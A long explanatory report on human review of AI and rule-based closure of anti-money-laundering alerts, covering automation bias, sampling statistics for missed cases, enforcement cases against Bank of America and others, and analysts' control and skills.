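In the example where the system clears 10,000 alerts, 20 of them wrongly, reviewers who catch 30% of the mistakes find six and miss 14. They will also reverse some of the 9,980 correct closures. If they reverse only 1% of these, they send about 100 harmless alerts for further investigation, so only one reversal in 18 is right.

The phishing trial shows how quickly that number can grow. The last two rows of this table apply its rates to the same 10,000 alerts:

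| Reviewers | Mistakes caught | Mistakes left | Correct closures reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% catch rate, 1% wrong reversals | 6 | 14 | 100 |
| Phishing analysts who saw the agent's verdicts (54% and 14%) | 11 | 9 | 1,397 |
| Phishing analysts without the agent (83% and 35%) | 17 | 3 | 3,493 |

At the earlier costs of $25 per review, $500 per needless investigation and $50,000 per missed case, the reviewers in the first row prevent $300,000 in losses and cost about the same. Those in the second row prevent $540,000 but cost nearly $950,000. The bank would lose money on the second group unless a missed case cost at least $88,000. A missed case might cost that much, because the $50,000 figure leaves out most of the harm to victims.

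The phishing rates are not a reliable forecast for bank alerts. Bono's trial gave analysts four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so they had good reason to flag anything doubtful. But any bank that tells its analysts to be more suspicious will face the same trade-off between catching more of the system's mistakes and reversing more of its correct decisions, so a catch rate means little without the rate of wrong reversals.

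Wrong reversals also harm customers, some groups more than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) discusses a lender who refuses a loan even though the model, with some uncertainty, rated the applicant a low risk. If lenders do this more often to members of a protected group, that group ends up worse off than if the model had decided alone. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences. In a compliance department, analysts could reopen alerts more readily for customers of some nationalities. A bank can check for this by comparing reversals across groups.

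### Ways to strengthen the reviews

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to hide the system's answer until the analyst has recorded her own. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that combining separate judgments from people and AI was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. In one of those experiments, online workers tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with a model that was right 87% of the time. That task is very different from detecting money laundering, but the reanalysis agrees with Bono's finding that analysts caught more wrong clearances when they had not seen the agent's verdict.

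In the loan experiment of *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), every participant first decided alone and could change the answer after seeing the AI's advice. A bank that copies this should keep a record of the analyst's original answer, because an analyst who always switches to the system's view provides no independent check. It also needs a rule for disagreements, such as closing an alert only if both answers agree and sending the rest to a senior analyst. The main drawback is that independent triage of every alert is the work the bank wanted to save, so it can realistically do this only for a sample or for its riskier closures.

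Planted test cases are cheaper, and they give analysts the feedback that the Joint Research Centre's participants lacked. The bank can copy Bono's method by taking an old case that proved suspicious, adding a plausible recommendation to close it and putting it in the queue. Someone must remove the test case afterwards so that it doesn't affect a real customer. If analysts catch 30 of 100 planted cases, the true catch rate is probably between 21% and 39%, which is precise enough to be useful. Ten cases per analyst are too few to judge individuals, because someone who catches three could have a true rate from 7% to 65%.

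The tests can also raise the catch rate they are meant to measure. Adding 200 planted mistakes to the 10,000 closures would raise the share of wrong ones from 0.2% to about 2.2%, and analysts who find mistakes more often will probably look harder for them. This helps while the bank continues the tests, but the catch rate may fall after it stops. Planted cases also resemble crimes the bank has already recognised, so they show little about whether analysts would catch new ones. Checking that requires sampling real closed cases.

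Showing analysts the evidence against a recommendation has some experimental support. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), a language model commented on individual facts about a case, such as a person's education, and an algorithm chose which comments to show. Some of them contradicted the AI's recommendation. Participants made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately, but they were predicting people's incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime. The triage system that Torres and colleagues designed already lists contradicting facts, so banks could use that design to test the idea on alerts. However, a model that missed a fact when recommending closure may miss it again when listing objections. A separate search of the bank's records that the agent doesn't control is a better source for that list.

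Bono attributes about four fifths of the agent's productivity gain to smaller queues. His queues shrank because the agent closed the emails it considered harmless, so this is the same argument as the one for automatic approval. The trial did not test whether an analyst with 60 files a day examines each one better than an analyst with 120. A bank could test this by giving two teams queues of different lengths with the same planted cases.

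Neither Bono nor Gaudeul and colleagues tested rotating reviewers. Rotation could help break habits, since an analyst who has confirmed hotel suppliers' alerts for six months may have stopped reading them. But it also moves her away from customers she has learned to understand, and her replacement may catch less at first. Rotation would not have helped Citibank if the next three employees had learned the same wrong instructions.

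## Can a bank know what its automatic closures missed?

The case for letting software close alerts depends on how few of those alerts are suspicious. In the invented bank's lowest score band, two of the 4,000 alerts that the software closes each month are suspicious, and the band would not qualify for automatic closure if there were three. No one reads the closed files, so the bank has to estimate the number of suspicious alerts by testing.

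### Why missed cases are hard to see

A customer who loses money to a fraudster usually complains, so a bank soon learns which payments it should have stopped, but nobody tells it which money-laundering alerts it should have kept open. The reports it files also provide little feedback. Most of the Danish reports that Axelsen and colleagues mention received no follow-up, and a report expresses only a suspicion. In practice, a bank counts an alert as suspicious if one of its investigators thought it deserved a report.

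Under that definition, a model trained and tested on old cases can score well by repeating the analysts' mistakes. Suppose the bank has 1,000 old alerts, and 50 of them were suspicious. Its analysts recognised 40 and closed the other ten, so those ten are labelled harmless. A model that copies the analysts perfectly will score 100% against these labels while missing a fifth of the suspicious alerts. A better model that flags all 50 will score lower, because the test counts the extra ten as false positives.

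Automation can make the labels worse. Once software closes a band of alerts, analysts stop making fresh judgements about it. If the bank then treats those closures as examples of harmless activity, the next model will learn the mistakes of the last one. Even without machine learning, one analyst's mistake can become a permanent rule. *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) describes a system at Bank of America that automatically released payments if their alerts matched criteria that an analyst had earlier cleared as a false positive.

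Written reasons make such mistakes easier to correct, because someone can return to an old closure and see what the analyst overlooked. American firms are free not to document these decisions, but a firm that saves time this way loses some of the evidence it would need to check a model's labels.

### Looking just below the threshold

Below-threshold testing can start with activity that fell just short of triggering an alert. Suppose a rule raises an alert when a customer sends more than €75,000 to one foreign payee within 30 days. To test it, the bank picks customers who sent between €60,000 and €75,000, and investigators treat them as if the rule had flagged them. The yield is the share of these cases that end in a suspicious activity report.

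If 5% of the cases just above the threshold lead to reports and 4% of those just below it do too, the threshold is too high. The bank should lower it and test the cases just below the new threshold, repeating this until the share that lead to reports falls to a level it has decided it can accept. That share is usually smaller among cases further below the threshold, so the bank cannot apply the 4% figure to every case below it.

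This kind of test can only improve rules that the bank already has. If no rule covers money orders, there is no threshold for them to fall just below. To find gaps like that, the bank has to list its products and check which ones its monitoring covers.

A bank can run the equivalent test on automatic closures by drawing closed alerts at random and having an investigator work through each one in full. The investigator should not see the software's score or reasons, because the phishing analysts in Bono's trial missed far more of the agent's mistakes when they could see its verdicts.

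### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a bank's software closes 60,000 alerts a year, and investigators examine 300 of them at random and find nothing wrong. The software may still have missed something in the other 59,700.

If the true share of wrong closures is p, the chance that n random samples are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, we set this chance to 5%:

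(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if 300 sampled closures contain no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3/300, or 1%, so the software could still be missing about 600 cases a year. If the true rate were above 1%, a sample with no misses would turn up less than 5% of the time.

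The rule assumes that investigators recognise every missed case they examine. If they spot only 80%, the bank must divide the bound by 0.8. The table shows both versions, at 20 minutes per test:

| Clean random samples | Upper bound | Missed cases in 60,000 | If testers spot 80% | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 600 | 750 | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60 | 75 | 1,000 hours |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 30 | about 38 | 2,000 hours |

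Testing 3,000 closures takes about two thirds of one analyst's year. Reviewing all 60,000 would take 20,000 hours, so the bank uses 5% of the time it saved to learn that it is probably missing fewer than 75 cases. A bank that says it can't spare that time is hard to take seriously. A test of 300 is much less useful, although "300 files tested, no errors found" would look good in a report to the board.

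If testers find one missed case in a sample of 3,000, the best estimate is 20 missed cases in the whole year, or 25 if testers spot only 80% of them. The upper bound rises from 3/n, which applies when testers find none, to about 4.7/n. That allows for up to 95 missed cases in the year, before correcting for cases testers overlook.

Sampling can reveal that a band is ten times worse than the bank believed, but it is much worse at confirming that a band just qualifies. The invented bank's limit was 0.0625%, and the true rate in its lowest band was 0.05%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, using testers who spot 80% of misses, the bank would typically have to test more than 100,000 closures, but the band produces only 48,000 a year. The bank should therefore automate only bands that appear to be far below the limit.

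The correction for testers also assumes that they overlook cases at random. If they cannot recognise a forged invoice, they will miss every case that depends on one, and the bound will not include those cases no matter how many files they examine. Giving some files to specialists who can contact suppliers and check company registers would find more of these cases than another 3,000 quick reviews.

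### Sampling more where the risk is higher

A random sample consists mostly of routine files. If 6,000 of the 60,000 closures concern newly opened companies and the rest concern established customers, a sample of 3,000 would include only about 300 closures for new companies. The bank could instead test 1,500 from each group.

If testers find 15 missed cases among the new companies and one among the established customers, the bank has to scale up each group separately:

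(15/1,500) × 6,000 + (1/1,500) × 54,000 = 60 + 36 = 96

Applying the sample's raw rate of 16 misses in 3,000 tests to all the closures would wrongly give 320 missed cases, because new companies make up a far larger share of the sample than of the closures. The bank can also use weighted sampling to decide where to act. It could send alerts on new companies back to analysts, which would remove 60 of the estimated 96 missed cases and add only 6,000 reviews.

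However, the weights reflect what the bank already considers risky. If it tested only new companies, launderers could use old ones, and the bank would never notice. The bank therefore needs to test some randomly chosen closures from every group, including the groups that appear safest.

### Before launch and afterwards

Before the software closes any alerts, a bank can get a first estimate of what automatic closures would miss. In a parallel run, the software records which alerts it would have closed, while analysts decide every alert as usual without seeing the software's answers. The bank then looks at the alerts that the software would have closed but the analysts reported.

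In a three-month parallel run, the invented bank's lowest band would contain 12,000 alerts, about six of them suspicious. If analysts recognise five, the upper bound on the share of suspicious alerts is about 0.09%, or 0.11% after correcting for analysts catching only 80% of them. The analysts had to review these alerts anyway, so the only drawback for the bank is that its savings start three months later. But a parallel run cannot show how criminals will behave once they discover which alerts nobody reads.

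A model can get worse after launch, even if nobody alters the software, because customers, products or criminals change. The bank can look for this deterioration, called drift, by comparing its current mix of customers and scores with the mix at launch, and it should repeat its tests whenever it adds a product or grows quickly. In May 2026, the OCC ordered Community Federal Savings Bank in New York to improve its controls, which it contrasted with the significant growth in the bank's payment activity since 2020, according to Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026).

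Spreading the sample over the year also helps. Automatic suspension would not catch the gang that slipped 100 suspicious alerts into the lowest band in a month. But if investigators test 250 of that month's closures, they can expect the sample to include about six suspicious ones and should recognise about five. The chance that they find none is below 1%. If the bank instead tests 3,000 files every December, the gang could go undetected for most of a year.

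### Bank of America

Bank of America tested below its threshold for years. The tests worked, but the bank did not act on the results.

Bank of America's monitoring system, Event Processor, gave points to alerts and grouped them by customer. It generally opened a case only if a group reached 20 points within 13 months, according to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), a lawyers' summary of the orders that followed. The bank had originally set this threshold by "stakeholder judgment" and kept it until December 2023. Some high-risk factors earned only one point, so a customer whose alerts earned one point each could trigger 19 of them in 13 months without the system opening a case.

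Many of these groups were not weak enough to justify holding them until more activity appeared. When the bank tested groups that scored just below 20, between 38% and 45% led to suspicious activity reports, compared with only 14% of retail alerts in EY's survey. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the bank counted groups of alerts and EY counted single alerts, but Bank of America was apparently ignoring activity more suspicious than much of what other banks paid people to investigate.

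The bank's validation reports repeatedly flagged the badly set weights and the high yields below the threshold. In 2021 the bank recalibrated the system and, on balance, lowered the weights, which made it harder for a group to reach 20 points. Legal 500 reports that the bank framed the recalibration as "case load reduction" with a "permissible" loss of reports.

The idea of a permissible loss can be defensible, since every approval limit accepts some missed cases. But for most of the period the bank had not set a numerical tolerance for missed cases in advance, so managers could call almost any loss permissible after they had seen how many staff it would take to avoid it.

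A test in 2023 again showed gaps in the controls. The bank's global head of financial crimes at the time had a senior manager repeat it, and the second result was that the system was "working as intended". Repeating a test because its result is unwelcome makes the test weaker, even if everyone is honest. A faulty system with a 5% chance of passing one test has nearly a 10% chance of passing at least one of two.

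When the bank finally lowered the threshold, it expected to double the number of investigations and need about 750 more people. UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026) puts the increase at about 16,000 investigations a month. Each new employee would therefore handle about 21 a month, or one every six hours, assuming 130 working hours a month.

These figures allow a rough check of whether the extra work was worthwhile. At the earlier rate of $25 for 20 minutes, a six-hour investigation costs about $450. If a missed case costs $50,000 and the catch rate is 80%, then under the rule from the discussion of risk limits, the bank could skip an investigation only if the chance of suspicious activity was below about 1.1%. The yield just below the threshold was more than 30 times that.

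A one-time look-back then identified nearly 8,900 missed reports, covering nearly $4 billion of activity. IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026) notes that suspicious activity does not prove that the customers broke the law.

The OCC measured the damage differently, finding that between 18% and 44% of the suspicious activity the system captured from 2019 to 2023 never reached an investigator, as Crowley and Priamursky report from its order. The bank also had too few staff for the alerts it did escalate. In 2024, 200,000 alerts had no investigator assigned. Lowering a threshold achieves little if a bank doesn't have enough staff to investigate the additional alerts.

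Event Processor gave only limited coverage of deposits such as money orders. Two online car auction businesses received more than 680,000 money orders between October 2020 and May 2025. Many were in sequence, for round amounts, and totalled just under the $3,000 level that triggers an identity check. Random tests of low-scoring groups could easily have missed this. A simpler measure, the share of investigations prompted by outside events such as subpoenas and police inquiries, might have led the bank to ask what its system was missing. That share was more than a third for several years, and any bank can calculate it from its own case files.

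### The orders against Bank of America

The OCC acted first, in December 2024. Its *Consent Order* (2024) found a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds for opening investigations and a failure to provide enough resources for them. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings.

The order requires tests like those in this section. The bank must document how it sets and adjusts thresholds, test them periodically, and have someone independent validate the data, models and rules. It must also find the areas its automated systems do not cover and monitor them manually. After each validation, the board must receive a written report of every case in which a deficiency kept potentially suspicious activity from review, what the bank did about it, and the tests that confirm the fix. Outside consultants must also look back for reports the bank should have filed.

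The requirement to inform the board is the most useful part because it takes the decision about what to do with a bad result away from the managers who would have to find 750 people. But an order cannot make a bank act quickly. According to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), which relays the OCC's announcement, the bank completed few of the significant steps and was still failing to escalate suspicious activity more than a year later. The OCC also said that the bank's internal auditors had missed long-standing problems that examiners later found.

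On 13 October 2026, FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on the bank, and the OCC imposed a $750 million penalty. FinCEN credits the OCC's penalty against its own, so the bank owes $1.2 billion for the two combined. A separate $11.6 million sanctions settlement brings the total to about $1.21 billion.

In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the bank admits that it wilfully broke the law from at least January 2018 to July 2025. To prove wilfulness in this kind of case, the government only has to show reckless disregard or wilful blindness, so the admission does not mean that the bank set out to help launderers. The bank said it had invested billions of dollars in technology, employed thousands of people to fight financial crime and was "far along" with the required work, according to Business Today's *Bank of America hit by $1.2 billion penalty*.

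The threshold also caused trouble at Merrill Lynch, the bank's brokerage arm, which had delegated most of its anti-money-laundering work to the bank's programme, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*. From April 2020 to September 2024, Merrill investigated only groups with a score of 20 or more. FinTech Global's *Why Merrill Lynch’s $7.5m penalty should worry AML teams* reports that internal analyses showed many lower-scoring groups would probably have led to reports, but the threshold stayed in place for years. Merrill neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. A firm that adopts another's threshold has to test it on its own customers and then be able to change it.

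### US Bancorp and TD Bank

Another American bank, US Bancorp, had disregarded its own tests before Bank of America did. In 2018, it settled with federal authorities, who said that it had capped the number of alerts to suit its staffing levels instead of setting thresholds according to risk. Prosecutors said that below-threshold testing at the bank had produced yields of between 30% and 80% over one year. The bank responded by stopping the tests instead of raising its caps.

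The two banks therefore failed in much the same way. Each had evidence that a large share of the activity just outside what its investigators reviewed was reportable, and accepting that evidence would have meant paying for more investigators. US Bancorp stopped the testing that produced the evidence, while Bank of America kept testing and explained the results away.

When TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024, the Justice Department said that about 92% of its transaction volume had gone unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024 because the bank had left whole types of payment, including most cheques, out of its automated monitoring. FinCEN's share of the penalties was $1.3 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over Money Laundering Failures*. Even if TD had tested thousands of closed alerts and found that every one was correctly closed, it would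 have learned nothing about the unmonitored 92%.

### From thresholds to AI agents

These cases are about thresholds, coverage and staffing, and none involves an AI agent that closed alerts wrongly. Crowley and Priamursky note that it is unclear whether Bank of America used AI, and that its automated systems followed fixed rules. They infer that banks take on more risk with AI, because its reasoning is harder to check than the fixed rules that went wrong here for almost seven years.

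The conclusion may be right, but the case does not establish it. The bank's own tests showed what was wrong with Event Processor, so an inability to understand the system does not explain why it failed for so long. The bank could have ignored equally clear test results from an AI system.

The incentive does carry over, because a bank saves money immediately by closing more alerts, and any penalty comes years later. Legal 500 reports FinCEN's finding that Bank of America probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. A bank that has dismissed its reviewers after introducing an AI agent will face the same cost of hiring new staff if a test result is bad.

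A bank can reduce this temptation by deciding in advance how it will respond to each result. For instance, it could set a tolerance of 0.1% and program its software to return a band of alerts to analysts if the upper bound exceeds that level. The people who run the tests should report to the board, not to whoever pays for the analysts.

An agent needs more testing than a threshold in one respect. A bank can apply a new threshold to last year's data and see exactly which cases would have changed. An agent may handle two nearly identical alerts differently because of how somebody worded an invoice, and a new version of its language model may change its decisions on all kinds of alerts. Three thousand tests that found no errors in the old version are weak evidence about the new one, so the bank has to restart its count of tests after a material change.

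### Manual review misses cases too

Supporters of automation object that banks have never held people to this standard. An analyst who closes an alert by mistake leaves as little trace as software does, and banks rarely measure how often analysts make such mistakes. The OCC's 2024 order is one sign that people's closures need testing too. It required Bank of America's look-back to include cases in which the bank had identified suspicious activity but failed to adequately support a decision not to report it.

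The invented bank's figures support the objection. It receives 500 suspicious alerts a month, and only two of them are in the lowest band, which the software closes. If analysts recognise 80% of the other 498, they miss about 100. If they also reviewed the lowest band, they would catch one or two more. A bank that tests its software but never its analysts ignores the source of most missed cases.

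This is a good argument for testing analysts, but the software still needs testing, because criminals can exploit a gap in software more reliably than an analyst's lapses. The comparison also depends on the band containing only two suspicious alerts, which the bank cannot know without sampling it.

In the fairest test, the bank would mix alerts closed by analysts with alerts closed by software, remove any sign of who made the decision, and give them to the same investigators. Because the software gets the easiest alerts, the bank would have to compare results within each score band. In bands that the software now closes alone, the bank would need to keep sending a random share of alerts to analysts for comparison.

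## How automation changes staff's control over their work

A bank that reviews a sample of its closed alerts needs analysts who can judge a case without the software and will speak up when they think the software is wrong. Automation can make such analysts harder to find, even if they still make every final decision.

Complaints that automation takes away analysts' agency tend to confuse three things. Formal authority is the power to decide a case under the bank's rules. Practical freedom to disagree is being able to use that power without falling behind or annoying a manager. The sense of agency is the feeling of being in control.

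An analyst who signs every closure has formal authority but little freedom to disagree if she is always behind on her target. The colleague who sets the limits for automatic closure controls thousands of cases a month, but he may not feel responsible for any of them because he never sees a customer's name.

People can also feel in control when they have very little control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to forecast students' test scores with the help of an imperfect algorithm. Participants were more willing to use it if they could adjust its forecasts, and how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. A bank could therefore make its staff happier with a system without giving them real influence over it.

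### Losing control while keeping the signature

Suppose the analyst from the earlier example, who decides 3,000 recommendations a month, needs 15 minutes to reject one because she has to write down her reasons. If she rejects one in 20, the 150 rejections take 37.5 of her 130 hours. That leaves less than two minutes for each of the other files, so whoever set her target assumed she would nearly always agree with the recommendations.

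Paperwork influenced analysts' decisions before AI agents arrived, often in favour of reporting. Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Experts' Perceptions in Money Laundering Risk Assessment*, interviewed nine specialists with an average of 13 years' experience. One said that whenever he chose not to report a transaction, he wrote up all his checks. Another filed a report if he had any doubt left, to "be on the safer side with the regulators". For both, reporting was the easier decision to defend. If the bank's approved system recommends closure and analysts have to explain only their disagreements, closing the alert may become the safer choice instead.

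Other people also decide which cases reach an analyst. *Banks as security actors* (Bosma, 2022) draws on three months in a large Dutch bank in 2018 and 28 recorded interviews with people who work on financial crime. Other staff used the analysts' results to help "tune" the monitoring system by changing its thresholds.

A bank can reduce its analysts' authority by tuning its alert software, without taking a decision away from any particular person. For example, analysts at a hypothetical bank review 10,000 alerts a month until the bank lets software close those in the two lowest score bands. The analysts still decide every alert they see, but they now see only 3,000 a month, and they may never have agreed to give up the other 7,000.

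Analysts also seldom learn whether a report helped rescue anyone or disrupt a trafficking ring, according to Bagnall's *Applying a "Human Lens" to AML Investigations*, a blog post for the software company Quantexa. Without that feedback, they may feel in control of the file but have little reason to feel in control of its outcome.

### What staff have told researchers

Studies of compliance staff suggest that analysts' discretion was already limited before AI agents arrived. Bosma spent one day beside an analyst who reviewed alerts. The analyst judged transactions by asking whether she would have made them in the customer's place, and other staff spoke of a "sixth sense". But when money had come through another bank, she could not trace it further, because she could search only her own bank's records. Questions for the customer went through a relationship manager or another unit.

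Specialists elsewhere in the bank considered alert work "mind-numbing". This suggests that the work had low status, but the specialists did not do it themselves, and one day with one analyst is too little to show how her colleagues felt about it.

Ogbeide and colleagues also ran five single-question polls on LinkedIn, with 1,497 participants from 109 countries. Asked what most influenced the quality of a risk assessment, 54% of 344 respondents chose their organisation's policy and 8% chose personal factors. In another poll, experience apparently did not make people more independent of the organisation. Respondents with more than ten years' experience were most likely to judge their accuracy by whether they had followed company policy, while less experienced staff put regulatory compliance first.

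The polls did not ask about AI, and the participants volunteered. Following policy can also be a sign of competence. The interviews are better evidence of pressure, because one specialist described feeling pushed to "tick the box" when there wasn't enough evidence for a definite judgement.

In *Financial crime and surveillance*, the sociologist Anthony Amicelle describes the algorithms banks use to monitor customers as "recommender systems" for analysts, who do further checks before making the final decision. He found most of these systems surprisingly simple, with basic if-then rules. In *Big data surveillance across fields* (2022), a study of a large North American bank, he concludes that the resulting mass surveillance falls well short of both the authorities' ambitions and critics' worst fears. Analysts who work with if-then rules still have to gather the evidence themselves, whereas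 an AI agent gathers it for them.

No published study appears to have measured compliance staff's sense of agency. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI Driven AML Systems*, a literature review, finds a "critical gap" in research on how people work with these systems. *Reorienting the lens* argues that researchers and policymakers often overlook what compliance professionals know from experience. The field is young enough that Pyper and Wiese (2026) titled their paper *An Exploratory Study of Sociotechnical Issues for Anti-Money Laundering Workers*.

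The closest experimental evidence comes from aviation. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) found that participants' sense of agency in a flight simulator fell as the automation took over more of the task. They measured it indirectly, using people's tendency to perceive less time between an action and its effect when they feel that they caused the effect.

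Analysts might react similarly, but the method suits actions whose effects follow within moments, and an analyst may never see the effect of closing an alert. A bank could instead introduce an agent in some teams first, ask staff in all teams how much in control they feel before and after the change, and compare the two groups.

### Who gets the time that automation saves

Automation can also improve analysts' work. For its report *Mind the gaps*, KPMG commissioned interviews with 20 compliance operations leaders at American banks in the first half of 2026. According to the report, AI tools write 50–70% of the text of suspicious activity reports and cut case preparation from 45 minutes to seconds. In sanctions screening, AI agents eliminate 80–90% of false-positive alerts. KPMG presents this as the end of "routine drudgery", allowing analysts to concentrate on judgement.

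This testimony comes from managers and was published by a firm that sells compliance services to banks. The managers can say how long case preparation takes, but their analysts are better placed to judge whether the work has improved. One manager insisted that a computer cannot be the "last actor" in deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report. But if AI agents do eliminate most false positives in sanctions screening before anyone reviews them, analysts make the final decision only on the alerts that remain.

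For the three analysts who used the money-mule system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, the share of alerts that proved justified rose from 61% under the old rules to more than 89%, so they had proportionally fewer false alerts to clear. They also suggested a new use for the system: picking out risky accounts that had moved little money so far and watching them for a few weeks. This gave analysts more control, because they could act before the crime and had a say in how to use the tool. However, the developers reported these results themselves, after only a month's use.

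Whether saved time gives analysts more control depends on what the bank does with it. Suppose an analyst used to handle six cases a day, spending 45 minutes preparing each one and 15 minutes judging it. If software does the preparation, her manager can ask for 24 cases a day, and she will spend the whole day making decisions with still only 15 minutes for each. If he asks for 12, she will complete twice as many cases as before and have 30 minutes to think about each.

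KPMG says executives often want to reduce headcount, while many compliance leaders would rather handle more work with the staff they have. According to Moody's *Managing team size to include AI Coworkers*, banks often assure regulators that AI will support investigators rather than replace them. Moody's, which sells compliance tools itself, advises compliance chiefs to "soften expectations" of job cuts among senior managers, but adds that the cuts may come over time. Staff therefore have good reason to ask whether their bank plans to cut jobs.

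Nordea, a large Nordic bank, plans to cut as many as 1,500 jobs as it shifts work to AI. In Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*, Dorrit Brandt of Finansforbundet, the Danish finance workers' union, says she cannot see a correlation between those cuts and what AI can do. European banks and unions agreed in 2024 to keep people "at the center of work organization", but Angelo Di Cristo of UNI Global Union now expects a big wave of dismissals. The European Banking Federation argues that labour shortages and strong unions may lead banks to retrain staff instead.

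These disputes are mainly about jobs, but job cuts also affect the remaining staff's control over their work. If a bank dismisses half its analysts because an agent saves half their time, the rest have no spare hours to question the agent. An analyst who expects more cuts may also hesitate to reverse the agent's decisions more often than anyone else on her team.

### Loss of skill

An analyst can disagree usefully only if she still knows how to investigate a case. The best-known recent evidence that routine use of AI may weaken a professional skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before the centres introduced it with those done without AI afterwards.

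Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The difference of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The 19 doctors were all highly experienced.

The study was observational, so the decline may have been due to differences in the patients or busier doctors rather than AI. The study also gives no direct evidence about bank analysts, whose skill lies in reading records and asking questions. But it shows why a bank should test whether its staff can still work unaided instead of assuming that experience protects them. *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* (Anderson, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 312 financial services leaders, about 60% of whom worried that over-reliance on AI could hold back employees' critical thinking.

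New staff might never acquire the skill. One bank that Bosma describes trained analysts on simple alerts, such as those for cash transactions, before moving them to riskier ones. Banks are likely to automate the simple alerts first. A recruit who sees only the hardest 1,000 alerts each month may learn a lot about suspicious customers but little about ordinary ones, and she needs to know both to tell them apart.

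### Responsibility without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a person who had little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. Elish compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control of the aircraft. Attention centred on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice for that situation.

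An analyst who confirms an AI agent's mistaken decision to close a file can be blamed for it, because the log shows her name beside the decision. Planted test cases can help the bank judge whether that is fair. If analysts with the same workload catch only 30% of such mistakes, most would probably have missed this one too, and disciplining her would not change the conditions that made the mistake likely. The bank would have a stronger reason to discipline her if her colleagues caught 95% and she had confirmed the closure without opening the file.

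A bank can face a similar problem. An employee told Bosma that when the police secretly ask for information about a customer, the bank is not allowed to end the relationship in response, but could still be liable if something happens in the meantime.

Britain's senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, is meant to place responsibility higher up. It requires banks to state what each senior manager is responsible for. The money laundering reporting officer, who receives staff's suspicions and decides whether to report them, is one of these senior managers. If a bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, the FCA can penalise the manager, but it must show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Ordinary staff must also follow conduct rules, including a duty to act with skill, care and diligence.

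This is a sensible answer to the crumple zone, provided that managers control what they answer for. Anderson notes that banks typically divide responsibility for an AI system between technology, operations, compliance and other departments. A reporting officer may answer for missed reports even though the technology department chose the model and the finance director refused to pay for testing. Anderson also argues that employees feel less ownership when they are distant from the system's decisions, the system is opaque and responsibility is divided, and that this makes them less willing to intervene when something feels wrong. Anderson is a lawyer and did not measure this effect, but the argument is consistent with the flight simulator results.

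Thomas Haider's case shows how personal liability can work in the United States. Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, a money transfer company, from 2003 to 2008, when swindlers were using some of its outlets to collect money from their victims. In 2014 FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on him, and the government sued to collect it. He argued that the law did not allow such a penalty against an individual, but in 2016 a federal court let the case go ahead. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban on compliance work for money transmitters.

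In the settlement, Haider accepted responsibility for failing to close outlets after receiving strong signs that they were complicit. He also accepted that he had organised the compliance programme so that the fraud department's information generally did not reach the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports. Those analysts had formal authority over their cases but lacked facts that other MoneyGram employees had.

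The government argued that Haider had the power to act and did not use it, so he is not a clear example of a moral crumple zone. But his control may have had limits. When MoneyGram itself settled in 2012, prosecutors said that sales executives had stood in the way of closing suspect outlets. An expert comment in The Banker's *'A rounding error'* (2026), republished by the think tank RUSI, supports personal liability as long as it reaches the right people and "not just the convenient small fry".

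### Ways to give control back

The simplest reform is to let analysts overrule the system without penalty. A bank can check whether this works by comparing how often they do so at different times of the month. If analysts reverse 3% of recommendations in the first week and 1% in the last, when their targets are due, they are probably keeping their doubts to themselves, since the system is unlikely to have become more accurate within the month.

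A single veto at the end also comes too late to influence much of the work. Ruta Merkeviciute of the European Banking Authority, the EU's banking rulemaker, told Insurance Journal that people should check AI processes at several points. An analyst who can tell an agent early to ask for the hotel contract will have more control than one who receives a finished recommendation to close.

Analysts can also help set thresholds, drawing on what they notice in their cases. But a looser threshold reduces their workload and a tighter one may protect their jobs, so the bank still needs independent tests of any change they propose. The forecasting experiment suggests that analysts may welcome even token influence. The bank could check whether their influence is more than token by counting how many of their proposals led to a test or a new threshold.

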